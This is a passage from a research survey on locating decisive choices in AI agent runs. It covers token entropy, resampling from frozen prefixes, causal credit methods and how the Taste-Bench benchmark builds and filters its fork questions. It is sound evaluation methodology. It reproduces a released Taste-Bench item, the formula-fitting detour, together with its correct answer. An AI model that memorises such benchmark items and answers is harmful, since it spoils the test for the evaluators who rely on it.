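Other experiments give conflicting evidence about what high entropy marks. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews attempts to shorten reasoning by deleting tokens or steps. In one, deleting high-entropy steps sharply reduced accuracy, while in another, deleting high-entropy tokens could improve it. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) found that entropy did not predict which of 200 tokens a model could do without, but few removals had a detectable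 effect, which left little for entropy to predict.

### Resampling at entropy jumps

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested more directly whether entropy finds places where a solution can go different ways. They wanted a program that revises a mathematical solution to cut it where the model chose its approach. Entropy often stays high for a while after such a choice, as the model works out the consequences, so they looked for the onset:

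Δₜ = max(0, Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁)

For each of the 500 problems in the standard MATH500 set, they generated one solution and picked ten cut points, five from the 10% of positions with the largest jumps and five from the 10% with the smallest. For each cut, they kept the text before it and generated the rest 16 times.

| | Largest jumps | Smallest jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized edit distance between continuations | 0.287 | 0.216 |
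| Distinct final answers, as a share of continuations | 0.63 | 0.47 |

So jumps do carry information about where continuations diverge, but the difference is modest. Sixteen continuations gave about ten different answers after a large jump and seven or eight after a small one. Most positions with small jumps can't be decisions themselves, but their continuations can still differ because resampling the rest of a solution also resamples every later decision. An early cut leaves more later decisions than a late one, so the comparison is only clean if both groups of positions are about equally far into the solutions.

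More varied answers also don't show that one option at the cut was better than another. Zhou and colleagues prove that cutting at jumps explores the possible solutions faster, but they assume that jumps occur at branch points and nowhere else, so their proof can't support that claim.

### From tokens to an agent's actions

GACA provides a rare test on agents, in the household simulator ALFWorld, where a model types commands to find and move objects. Its score for a step is the average surprise of the tokens in the agent's response,

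−(1/n) Σ log p(token)

divided by the average for the whole run. A response gets a high score if the model was unlikely to write it, whether because of the action or the phrasing.

To test the score, the researchers took a trained 1.5-billion-parameter agent and drew two steps from one run on each of 32 tasks. At each of these 64 states they sampled 32 fresh responses, parsed them, and computed the probability that two responses would execute different actions:

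D = 1 − Σ nᵤ(nᵤ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here nᵤ is the number of responses that executed action u, and n is 32. Mean disagreement was 0.179 at the higher-scoring step of each pair and 0.104 at the lower-scoring one, a difference of 0.075 with a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.133. So surprise in the text is related to uncertainty over actions on average, but it is much less informative about single steps. At 41 of the 64 states, all 32 responses executed the same action, and in half of the pairs the two steps had the same disagreement.

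Whether these uncertain steps matter for the outcome is a separate question, and the GACA analysis has a useful formula for it:

C = ½ × D × E[(Q(U) − Q(U′))² | U ≠ U′]

C is the variance of the expected outcome Q across the actions the agent might take. It depends on how often two sampled actions, U and U′, differ, and on how far apart their expected outcomes are when they do. The argument that surprising steps matter more assumes that this gap is always at least some positive amount. That assumption could easily fail when an agent chooses among five ways to search a kitchen, because they may all have nearly the same expected outcome.

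The researchers measured C at the same 64 states by running continuations from restored copies of the simulator. C averaged 0.171 at the higher-scoring steps and 0.250 at the lower-scoring ones. This difference is in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, but its interval, from −0.36 to 0.20, is too wide to show an effect either way. The agent had sampled only one action at 47 of the states, so nearly all the information came from the other 17.

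The scores helped in training. Shuffling them among the steps of each run lowered the agent's final success rate from 96.9% to 88.5%, which suggests they contain useful information. Each figure, however, averages over evaluation seeds rather than repeated training runs. The best direct measurement so far supports only the weaker claim that entropy detects wavering, and has not shown that wavering steps have larger consequences. That link could be stronger or weaker in a research agent than in a household one, because a research agent's actions are more varied and resource-intensive.

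### Adding a signal for changes of direction

An agent can change course without hesitating, and entropy alone will miss it. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, combines entropy with two other signals:

score = H + (1 − margin) + 0.5 × S

The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. S measures how much the average next-token distribution over the five tokens before a position differs from the average over the five tokens after it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. S grows when the model moves from, say, discussing learning rates to writing code that loads data. DRTC takes the eight positions with the highest scores, at least four tokens apart, and calls them pivots.

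With these weights, a large shift alone can't produce a high score. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, so a completely confident change of direction scores at most 0.35. An even choice between two synonyms scores 1.69 (0.69 for its entropy and 1 for its zero margin) with no change of direction. An evaluator who wants to find confident changes of direction would have to rank them separately.

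Chang reports that "learned pivots" had stronger effects than random spans in 355 of 500 mathematics problems. Both conditions use the same pivots but block the model's attention to different earlier stretches of text when it reaches them. A separate test is therefore needed to show whether positions chosen by confidence beat random positions.

### Sure and wrong

The hardest case for entropy is an agent that confidently makes a bad choice. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, seem at first to show that this is common. They ran 64 continuations from every token of mathematical solutions by seven small models and looked for "cliffs", tokens after which the estimated chance of success drops sharply. In Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of cliffs were tokens to which the model had given more than 99% probability. The share was 9.0% in Llama-3.2-1B, and it rose with model size in both model families.

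However, a token that the model writes 99% of the time can't lower its chance of success by more than one percentage point. The chance before the token is an average over everything the model might write next, and this token carries 99% of the weight in that average. Ko and colleagues count only drops of at least 18 points, so their cliffs at near-certain tokens are almost certainly sampling errors. Some such errors will occur when comparing noisy estimates at every token of hundreds of solutions. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that most of the apparent movement between neighboring positions is noise of this kind.

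Confident mistakes may still be common. Redrawing from the same policy can't find them, but a second model can help. *TIP* (2026) studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. Training on the half of tokens with the highest entropy usually worked as well as training on all of them, but keeping fewer tokens often did worse. The paper attributes this to useful tokens where the small model is confident but diverges from the larger one. An evaluator could similarly give the prefix to a stronger model and flag steps where that model would act differently, although a disagreement doesn't establish which model is right.

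### Temperature, training and access

Entropy depends on a policy's settings as well as the policy itself, so a threshold that works for one agent may fail for another. In the 95/5 habit, for example, changing the temperature changes the entropy even though the two experiments stay the same. If a single token settles the choice, the entropy is 0.29 bits at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1 and the entropy falls to 0.03 bits. At 2, the entropy is 0.69 bits.

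Training also changes entropy values. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy falls as a model becomes more confident, so it replaces the fixed threshold with a percentile, such as the top 10% of tokens in each response. However, a percentile always flags something. Flagging the top 10% of steps in a 300-step run would give 30 fork points even if the run had only two real decisions, or none.

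The ranking of positions by entropy seems more stable than the entropy values. Wang and colleagues found that about 87% of the positions in the top fifth were the same before and after a model's reinforcement learning. The top fifth differs more between models. Connectives and formatting make up as much as 41% of it in some models, but at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models that Papamichalis and Ruane measured. An evaluator who tests a new agent on an old agent's prefixes should recompute the entropy for the new agent, since its high-entropy positions may be different.

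Some providers of hosted models don't return token probabilities, so token entropy can't be computed for those models. The disagreement measure D still works because it needs only repeated samples, but taking 32 samples at each of 300 steps means generating 9,600 responses, many from a very long prefix. Each sample should start before the agent's reasoning for that turn, or the measured disagreement will be misleadingly close to zero.

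The grouping is also harder for research agents. ALFWorld executes short commands that a parser can compare exactly, but a research agent may write 200 lines of code, and two scripts can differ in every line and still run the same experiment. A language model could group scripts by meaning, as ForkSCOPE does when it merges paraphrases, but its errors would affect the entropy.

### Entropy as a shortlist

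Entropy is best used to narrow the search. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* picks candidate positions by entropy, replaces the token at each one, and generates continuations to see whether the replacement changes anything downstream. This filters out choices between wordings such as "company" and "company's" with little compute. For a research agent, the equivalent is to rank steps by token entropy where it is available, sample and group actions at the top few dozen, and generate full continuations only where the agent proposes options that differ in substance.

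This procedure removes false alarms but can't recover a step that was never shortlisted. The 95/5 leak check, for example, would probably drop out in the first round. An evaluator who cares about such habits has to find those steps another way, such as by checking where a stronger model disagrees, and then force the neglected option.

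## Where do sampled continuations part ways, and which partings matter?

High entropy at a step suggests that an agent might act differently there, but not that the alternative would change the result. To find that out, an evaluator has to let the agent continue and look at the scores. The evaluator can run the agent several times from the beginning of a task and see where the runs differ, or restart one recorded run many times from the same prefix. The two procedures are easy to confuse because both produce runs that diverge, but only restarting from a shared prefix can tie a difference in outcome to a particular step.

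### Where independent runs first differ

Independent runs of the same task differ almost immediately. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of three models on 500 software bugs and recorded the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median was the fifth token at its usual temperature and the 56th even with sampling randomness turned off. In general, the first difference fell within the first 1% of the run.

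*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compares actions instead of tokens. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search and read Wikipedia passages. The runs diverged by step 2 on 18.8% of tasks overall, but on 50.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and only 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These figures depend heavily on what counts as the same action. In a separate analysis of 100 questions, pairs of Claude runs agreed only 74% of the time at step 2. The first analysis found that Claude's runs had diverged by then on at most 12 of the 200 questions, which is too few to produce that much disagreement, so the second must use a stricter definition of the same action.

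Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks with simulated tools and found that 60% of first differences between runs came in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run. The result is therefore weak evidence about runs with hundreds of steps.

Early agreement is also a poor guide to success. Mehta's measure of agreement at step 2 predicted whether the majority answer would be right with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the model, which is close to chance. Measures that used all ten complete runs did better, at 0.62 to 0.78. In Yagubyan's tasks, agents that called tools in a similar order across runs were right 90% of the time, against 61% for those with more varied orders. Differences in the arguments they gave the tools had no detectable relation to correctness.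 Hard or vague tasks may cause both varied behavior and failure, but the pattern still suggests that many early differences are harmless.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs on a bug in the web framework Django that were identical for 93 tokens but had opposite outcomes. At token 94, one run proposed to "search for" a class and the other to "check" the source code. The first searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. The paper traces the failure back to the wording, but the narrower search had found the right file, and the agent could have misplaced the method after either search. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the wording caused the failure. That would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94.

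The first difference between two sampled runs is seldom the decisive one. If two runs match on each token with probability 0.87, half of all pairs will have split by the fifth token, whatever the task. After that, each run makes all its remaining decisions separately, and any of them could account for the difference in outcome. Two research runs might open with different sentences, then read the same files and make the same bad choice of dataset three hours later.

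Comparing runs also misses mistakes that every run makes. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the agent used at most two different action sequences in ten runs and its majority answer was wrong.

### When research runs settle on different ideas

For research, a more useful question is where runs first pursue different ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) reports eight runs of one agent on an optimization problem from a programming contest. The runs improved for a while, then leveled off at very different scores, from 68.3 to 100. Much more compute did not close the gaps.

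To identify the approaches in each run, Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite up to 51 submissions per run as descriptions of the algorithm. The model judged which submissions used similar approaches, and a program arranged them on a two-dimensional map. Across five tasks, the maps matched 85% of the judgments held back from the fitting, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each submission came from. Submissions from one run mostly stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin.

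On another contest problem, the two best runs were in one basin and all the others were in another. The weak case was job-shop scheduling, where the basins overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins there. The borders on all the maps may be artifacts, since a clustering algorithm will draw borders in almost any data. The sizes of the moves are better evidence. On a task of packing shapes into a rectangle, after the first quarter of the budget, no run moved more than 4.4 times the median distance between consecutive submissions.

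If that is typical, the choice of basin usually happens in the first quarter of a run. An evaluator looking for it should start with the steps that led to the first few submissions. Those steps come long after the fifth token and often long before the score stops improving.

An agent that has settled into a basin can still leave it. Cai and colleagues periodically copied the files from a run into four new branches, cleared the conversation, gave each branch about 6% of the total budget, and continued from the best one. In one shape-packing run, three branches stayed where they were. The fourth moved 43 times the median distance in its first submission, and the run finished at 93.9, against a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. The distance depends on how the map is drawn (another method gave 10 times the median), but both methods showed a much larger jump than any in an ordinary run.

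The conversation seems to be part of what keeps a run on the same path. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary runs averaged 0.45 across 11 tasks. The average was 0.57 with branching alone, 0.55 with clearing the conversation alone, and 0.71 with both branching and clearing the conversation.

Restarting a run from a frozen prefix keeps the earlier conversation, which can hold the agent to the same approach. If 20 continuations all refine the same algorithm, the agent might still have found a better one with a clean start. An evaluator can collect other options by running a few continuations with the conversation cleared, then compare the options fairly by making the agent take each one from the original prefix.

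A flat score is also an unreliable sign of where to look for branching decisions. Cai and colleagues first tried to branch whenever progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the trigger fired, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting it. They switched to branching at fixed points, a third and two thirds of the way through.

### Redrawing one step

Restarting from a frozen prefix makes it possible to ask about one step at a time. In Shah's Causal Agent Replay, the procedure for step k is:

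1. Restore the state just before step k.
2. Draw a new action from the same policy.
3. Let the agent run forward to the end and score the result. Repeat this K times.
4. Compare the distribution of scores with the recorded outcome, and put a confidence interval on the difference.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the history or switch to another model from step k onward. Redrawing is the basic operation because it changes only the results of random sampling.

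Suppose a research agent names an output folder, decides whether to clean its dataset, and then trains a model. The agent cleans the data half the time. The run succeeds with probability 0.9 if the data is cleaned and 0.1 if it isn't. In the recorded run, the agent skipped the cleaning and failed.

| Redrawn step | Kept from the recorded run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the folder | Nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
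| 2. Clean the data or not | Folder name | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| 3. Train the model | Folder name, uncleaned data | 0.1 |

The folder's name has no effect on success, but renaming it appears to raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.5, as much as reconsidering the data does. This happens because an agent that restarts from step 1 also makes a new decision at step 2, and that second decision makes the run succeed. The same confound affects every step before a decisive one, so we can't tell from the size of the effect which step mattered.

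Shah solves this by defining the commitment point as the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. In the example, this should be step 2, since by step 3 the agent has skipped the cleaning and the run will probably fail.

### More data can move the answer

But step 3 also has a small effect, because one time in ten, training goes well enough to rescue the run even with uncleaned data. So whether the rule stops at step 2 or goes on to step 3 depends on how many continuations the evaluator can run.

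Shah computes the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the K results with replacement to see how much their average varies. In a standard version of this, if the recorded run failed, the 95% interval excludes zero once at least four continuations succeed. That gives the following chances of detecting an effect:

| Continuations per step | Detected at step 2 | Detected at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
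| 10 | 83% | 1% |
| 20 | over 99% | 13% |
| 40 | over 99% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% |

On the same run, the rule usually selects the decision about the data when given 20 continuations, but almost always selects the training step when given 100.

The rule does worse when the damage is spread over many steps. Suppose a 50-step run starts with a 50% chance of success and every recorded action lowers it by one percentage point. The rule will still select one step, typically around step 40 with 20 continuations per step and around step 47 with 100.

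Noise in research scores adds another difficulty. Two training jobs with the same settings rarely reach exactly the same validation loss, so the average of many repeats will usually differ from the recorded loss. With enough repeats, the difference becomes detectable, and the rule selects the last training job even if the agent had nothing to decide there.

A better approach is to subtract neighboring estimates. If Vₖ is the average outcome when the agent restarts just before step k, then the recorded action at step k changed the expected outcome by

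Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

In the three-step example, the success rate changes by 0 for the folder name, −0.4 for skipping the cleaning and −0.1 for the training. These changes add up to the full drop from 0.5 to 0, most of which comes from the bad decision to skip the cleaning. The search for pivotal tokens in the Phi-4 report uses the same before-and-after comparison. With 20 continuations per step and a success rate near 0.5, each difference has a standard error of about 0.16, so only large drops can be distinguished from noise.

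Mahale tested Shah's rule on the artificial four-step chain from earlier. The second step retrieves a value, the fourth is a tool call that copies it correctly 90% of the time, and the outcome depends equally on both. The other two steps do nothing. Redrawing the first step had exactly the same effect as redrawing the retrieval, and the rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs. In the run Mahale works through in detail, subtracting neighboring estimates gives 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, which correctly singles out the retrieval.

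Mahale's remedy is to reuse the recorded run's random numbers after the redrawn step, so later steps change only if the new action changes them. The useless steps then have exactly zero effect, and the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval's effect was also exactly zero, because its two routes to the outcome canceled out.

Reusing random numbers is also much harder with a language model. Once two conversations differ, the same random number can select different tokens. In Mahale's calculations, two token distributions that overlapped by 82% produced matching tokens only 41% of the time with a vocabulary of 32, and as little as 0.4% of the time with much larger vocabularies. A more careful way of sharing the randomness produces matching tokens 82% of the time, but it needs access to both distributions at every token. Mahale did not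 test this on a language model.

Mahale doesn't regard Shah's rule as wrong, because it locates something different, the step where the outcome became inevitable. An engineer may want to know that step when deciding where to put a last safeguard. Testing research judgment requires finding the earlier step where the agent could have chosen better.

### Direct effects and joint causes

Resampling a step measures its total effect, which includes the effects of anything the agent does differently afterwards. An evaluator can measure the direct effect by changing the step while forcing all later actions to stay as recorded. In Mahale's detailed run, the retrieval has a total effect of 0.5, half of it direct and half through the tool call.

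The total effect is the better measure for most research decisions, since a direction is good partly because of what it leads the agent to try next. Forcing the old actions after a different decision can also produce an incoherent run. If the agent with the damaged embedding matrix had chosen fine-tuning over rescaling, its recorded command to keep the best scale factor would have had no scale factors to choose from. Direct effects are more useful when the later steps are mechanical, such as when testing whether another way of splitting the data changes the score under the same training script.

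Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose an agent reports a false result only if it splits its data badly and also skips the check for leaked test data, and each mistake independently happens 30% of the time when its step is resampled. The chance of a false result is 0.09 if both steps are resampled, 0.3 if one mistake is kept, and 1 if both are kept. Keeping the bad split adds 0.70 to that chance if the skipped check is also kept, but 0.21 if the check step is resampled.

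The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing credit, averages such contributions over every order in which the steps could be added:

φ = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

Each mistake gets 0.455, half of the full increase of 0.91. Shah ran a sampling version of this calculation on an artificial chain with the same numbers. It gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

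Computing Shapley credit for every step of a research run is infeasible because the number of combinations of kept and redrawn steps doubles with each step, from 8 for three steps to 1,024 for ten. Sampling the orders helps, but a single order over 300 steps still needs about 300 batches of continuations. Shapley credit also keeps some late actions while redrawing earlier ones, so it creates the same mismatched runs as direct effects do. It makes most sense for two or three decisions that an evaluator already suspects interact.

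### Resampling sentences of reasoning

Continuations take far fewer resources to sample when the agent is only thinking. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics questions, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and compared them with continuations that began with a newly sampled sentence in its place.

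Many of the new sentences said much the same thing as the original, which would hide its importance, so Bogdan and colleagues kept only replacements with a different meaning. They then measured

importance = D_KL( p(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence kept) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart.

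Sentences where the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more on average than sentences where it recalled a fact or did a calculation. One question asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started toward the wrong answer of 20, and its chance of success fell until sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal. From there, most continuations reached the correct answer of 19. Forcing an immediate answer at sentence 13 does not show this change, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. When Bogdan and colleagues used forced answers on all the solutions, calculations looked most important.

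This is better evidence that written plans are fork points than the studies of whether agents follow them, because it shows that a planning sentence can change an early preference for an answer. But the evidence comes from one small model on ten questions, selected because the model solved them 25% to 75% of the time. The selection makes sense, since resampling finds nothing if every continuation succeeds or every one fails. Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the difficulty of a logic puzzle, with runs differing most when the models did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. This is partly arithmetic, since a score between 0 and 1 can vary most near the middle.

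Keeping only replacements with a different meaning can leave few samples. If 95 of 100 new sentences repeat the original idea, the estimate rests on five continuations. A sentence can still look unimportant if the model would have reached the same idea another way. For example, if an agent has two separate checks that would each catch a leak, removing only one of them changes nothing, even though the agent needs at least one. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with such cases.

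They also tried signals from inside the model, which take less compute than resampling. Attention from certain parts of the network to a sentence correlated with that sentence's effect on later ones, but only at 0.22, which is too weak for attention to replace resampling.

### Redrawing the final conclusion

Another test that takes little compute is to resample only the final judgment in a run. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this in *Divergent Paths* with AgentClinic, a simulation in which a model acting as a doctor questions a patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they took 200 finished runs, removed the diagnosis from each, and had the model make a new one ten times from the same evidence.

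| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong | Between 20% and 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, the diagnosis was still undecided in 17% to 34% of runs after all the evidence had been gathered. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the four, the interview nearly always determined whether the diagnosis would be right. So the last point where resampling changes the outcome can come earlier for one model than for another on the same task, and an evaluator can't assume that fork points found with one model will apply to another.

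A stable diagnosis isn't necessarily a correct one, because the table counts ten identical mistakes as agreement.

Research agents make comparable judgments when they draw a conclusion from a set of estimates. An evaluator could freeze a run after the last experiment and have the agent write its conclusion ten times. This needs ten responses and no new training, so it is worth doing before any more ambitious resampling. It tests only how the agent interprets the evidence, not whether it ran the right experiments.

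### What it costs when a run takes days

Most research decisions come earlier, and their continuations include real experiments. In Cai and colleagues' 13 tasks, the budget for a single run was about $60 to $1,000 of model usage, and the median time to use it up ranged from 5 to 107 hours across tasks. Most of that time went to the agent's own programs and training jobs, and the dollar figures exclude their computing costs.

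Restarting a 300-step run 20 times from every step produces 6,000 continuations. If each costs half as much as a full run on average, studying this one trajectory costs as much as 3,000 full runs, or between $180,000 and $3 million at those prices.

Repeatedly dividing the run in half is much cheaper. The evaluator estimates the expected outcome at the start, middle and end, picks the half with the larger change, and divides it again. About ten prefixes are enough to narrow 300 steps down to one, so 20 continuations at each would cost roughly $6,000 to $100,000. This method works well if the expected outcome has one large drop. But if a good decision and a bad one fall in the same half, their effects can cancel, and the search will then pick the other half.

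An evaluator can also run full continuations only at steps with high entropy or a written plan. The number needed depends on how much the choice affects the success rate. For an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.1, an evaluator needs about 20 continuations per option. Telling 0.5 from 0.4 takes about 390. At a fork halfway through a $100 run, comparing two options would cost about $2,000 in the first case and $39,000 in the second. Full continuations are therefore practical for measuring large effects at a few steps, but not for the small advantages that may separate two sensible research ideas.

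Running continuations in parallel saves time but not money. Stopping them early, as Cai and colleagues did with short trials of their branches, saves both, but it favors ideas that show gains quickly. A new architecture may look worse than a tuned old one after 6% of the budget and better by the end.

An evaluator could also stop a continuation once its outcome seems predictable. Gill and colleagues trained a small model to predict outcomes by comparing a partial run with successful and failed runs of the same task. At a strict confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early, which saved 20% of the steps, and 84% of its predictions for those runs were correct. On a benchmark of tool-calling tasks, it stopped 37% of runs early, which saved 16% of the steps, and 90% of those predictions were correct. On the medical diagnoses, its early predictions were close to chance, and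 on kinds of tasks missing from its training, it did no better than an untrained version.

A research version of the predictor would need to learn from many finished research runs, but the evaluator is trying to avoid finishing that many. It could also be biased against unusual ideas. If an agent tries something that none of the earlier successful runs tried, the predictor might stop the continuation as a likely failure, and the evaluator would never learn whether it was the better choice.

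## What can be learned from runs that later succeeded or failed?

Agents have already produced many thousands of finished runs with scores. An evaluator can look back through a failed run for the choice that led to the failure and place the fork point just before it. This requires no new experiments, and it can reveal choices that the agent made confidently or never mentioned in a plan.

The danger is that someone who knows how a run ended can nearly always find a choice that seems to explain it.

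### How Taste-Bench finds its forks

Pan and colleagues built Taste-Bench from two pools of graded runs. The first has 2,677 runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents on 517 software tasks. The second has 1,132 runs on 47 AI research and development tasks, which the evaluation organization METR had released publicly.

A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task, one that passed and one that failed. For the research tasks, Pan and colleagues started with 905 such pairs and kept 600, dropping those whose scores weren't comparable or whose logs were too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then read both attempts in each pair in full, along with their outcomes, and looked for the point where they took different directions. It wrote each direction as a short, neutral option. The option from the attempt that passed is the correct answer.

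A detour fork comes from a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a place where the agent took one direction, hit a failure, and then completed the task by taking another. The fork point is just before the agent took the first direction, and the correct answer is the second.

In one released detour question, the agent has to find the formula that gives Y from five variables. It has noticed that Y is close to 1/X4 and that the remainder falls as X3 rises. In the recorded run, it fitted a straight line to the remainder, but the closest formula of that kind was off by up to 0.54. It then tried each permitted function of X3 and found that Y = 1/X4 + cos(X3). The question is whether to try the straight line or the permitted functions first. A careful reader could work out the answer from the prefix, where the remainder runs from 0.541 to 1.000 and averages 0.840. These figures are nearly the same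 as those for the cosine of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which runs from 0.540 to 1 and averages 0.841.

A model that has to find a fork will usually produce one, so the instructions described rejection as a correct and preferred result. GPT-5.6 Sol had to reject a pair if the difference in outcome came mostly from a typo, a crash, a missing dependency or luck. It also had to reject pairs that used the same approach under different names, and pairs where earlier differences already showed which option was better. Experiments that timed out and scores that the agent had only predicted did not count as evidence. For detours, the main rule was to reject any recovery that nobody could have proposed before seeing the failure, such as raising a timeout named in the error message.

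Each detour also needed four quotations from the log, showing the first direction, its failure, the new direction and its success. A program checked that the quotations were exact and in the right order, and that the one showing failure contained a sign of it, such as an error message. This rules out invented events, but the choice may not have caused the failure that followed.

Pan and colleagues then used four other models to filter the questions in two rounds. They first gave the models only the two options and discarded a question as trivial if all four chose correctly. They then gave the models the task, the prefix, both continuations and both outcomes, and kept a question only if all four picked the labeled option.

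| Stage | Forks left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,657 | |
| Met the generator's rules | 1,809 | 39% |
| Wording did not give the answer away | 729 | 40% |
| All four judges picked the labeled option | 502 | 69% |

Research forks passed the two filters less often than software forks (19% against 32%), leaving 112 research questions. The 48 parallel ones come from only eight tasks, so one unusual task can noticeably affect the research results.

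### What the labels establish

The second filter mostly checks recorded outcomes rather than causes. The judges saw each option's score and whether it passed, and the prompt asked, "Which option produced the better outcome under the dataset's core metric?" A judge can answer that by comparing two numbers, without considering whether the choice contributed to the difference.

The filter still catches some bad labels. In one rejected question, an agent was trying to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. A combination of attacks had worked on 80% of trial images, while a one-pixel attack had worked on 43%. The label marked the one-pixel attack as the better choice because the combination later timed out on the full set. But the task stated no time limit, so the evidence in the prefix supported the combination.

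Pan and colleagues also had two people review 100 questions, 70 from the released set and 30 that the filters had removed. This was a better test because the reviewers could answer that neither decision was better or that the choice didn't explain the outcome. Pan and colleagues excluded the 28 of 200 judgments that had no clear preference. Of the remaining 172, 170 agreed with the label, which gives the reported 98.8%. Of all 200 judgments, 85% agreed with the label.

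The reviewers did not agree on which forks to exclude. Of the 100 questions, one expressed a preference on 87 and the other on 85, with 74 in common. That is the overlap expected if their exclusions were unrelated (0.87 × 0.85 × 100 = 73.95). Of the 26 questions that at least one reviewer excluded, both excluded only two. So people who see the outcomes readily agree on which option did better, but these two did no better than chance at agreeing on which forks had no clear answer. An evaluator looking for branching decisions mainly needs to judge which forks had a clear answer, and the 98.8% figure doesn't measure agreement on that.

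Another weakness of parallel forks is that the two attempts ran separately from the start. GPT-5.6 Sol judged their early parts to be equivalent, and the question shows only the successful attempt's prefix. After 56 steps, the median for these research forks, the two agents may have had different files, baselines and amounts of time left. Any of these differences could have helped one attempt pass, even if the advantage wasn't obvious from the log.

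This construction also lets models answer by predicting the agent's next move, without judging either option. The agent whose log they are reading went on to take the better option in a parallel fork but always took the worse one in a detour fork, so a model that only predicts the next move will tend to get parallel forks right and detour forks wrong.

Detours make up 330 of the 502 questions, and their labels rest on a weaker comparison. For each detour, the only recorded run took the worse option at the fork point and still completed the task, so the final outcome gives no evidence that the choice mattered. The better option might have saved time, which matters in the formula task because the agent was instructed to minimize computation. But the saving could be a single command or several hours, and the recovery may have worked partly because of what the agent learned from failing.

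### One run per option

Parallel forks do compare two outcomes, but each option has only one run. If the better option succeeds with probability p and the worse one with probability q, the chance that a pair with opposite outcomes favors the better option is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If two options have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, only the better one succeeds in 36% of pairs and only the worse one in 16%. An evaluator keeps just these pairs, so the label is correct in 0.36 / 0.52 = 69% of them.

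| Success rates | Pairs with opposite outcomes | Of these, better option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | neither is better |

The middle column shows why keeping only pairs with opposite outcomes does little to remove luck. Two equal options produce such pairs almost as often as options with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose 80% of the places where attempts diverge are choices between equal options, each with a success rate of 0.5, and the rest are choices between 0.7 and 0.3. About 78% of the pairs kept would then come from choices that made no difference.

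Adding runs makes the comparison more reliable, but slowly. If two options have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, five runs of each would favor the better option 79% of the time when the results aren't tied, and 20 runs of each would do so about 92% of the time.

These figures describe labels based on outcomes alone. Taste-Bench's labels should be better, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to cite events after the fork that connect the choice to the result. In some cases, such as the shuffled embedding matrix, such evidence is more useful than many repeated runs. Pan and colleagues did not rerun the options from the forks, so how much this requirement helps overall is unknown.

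A related experiment on 41 software tasks offers some evidence that the labels matter. A smaller agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, received notes describing the forks from earlier runs on the same task, including which option to take and which to avoid. Its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. However, notes from an earlier attempt may also reveal part of the solution. When a trained model chose which options to recommend, the success rate was still 33.7%, although that model had picked the right option only about 62% of the time on unseen software questions. This suggests that some of the benefit came from learning about the situation rather than from being told which option to take. Giving the agent the same notes with the two options reversed would help separate these effects.

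### Asking for the decisive step

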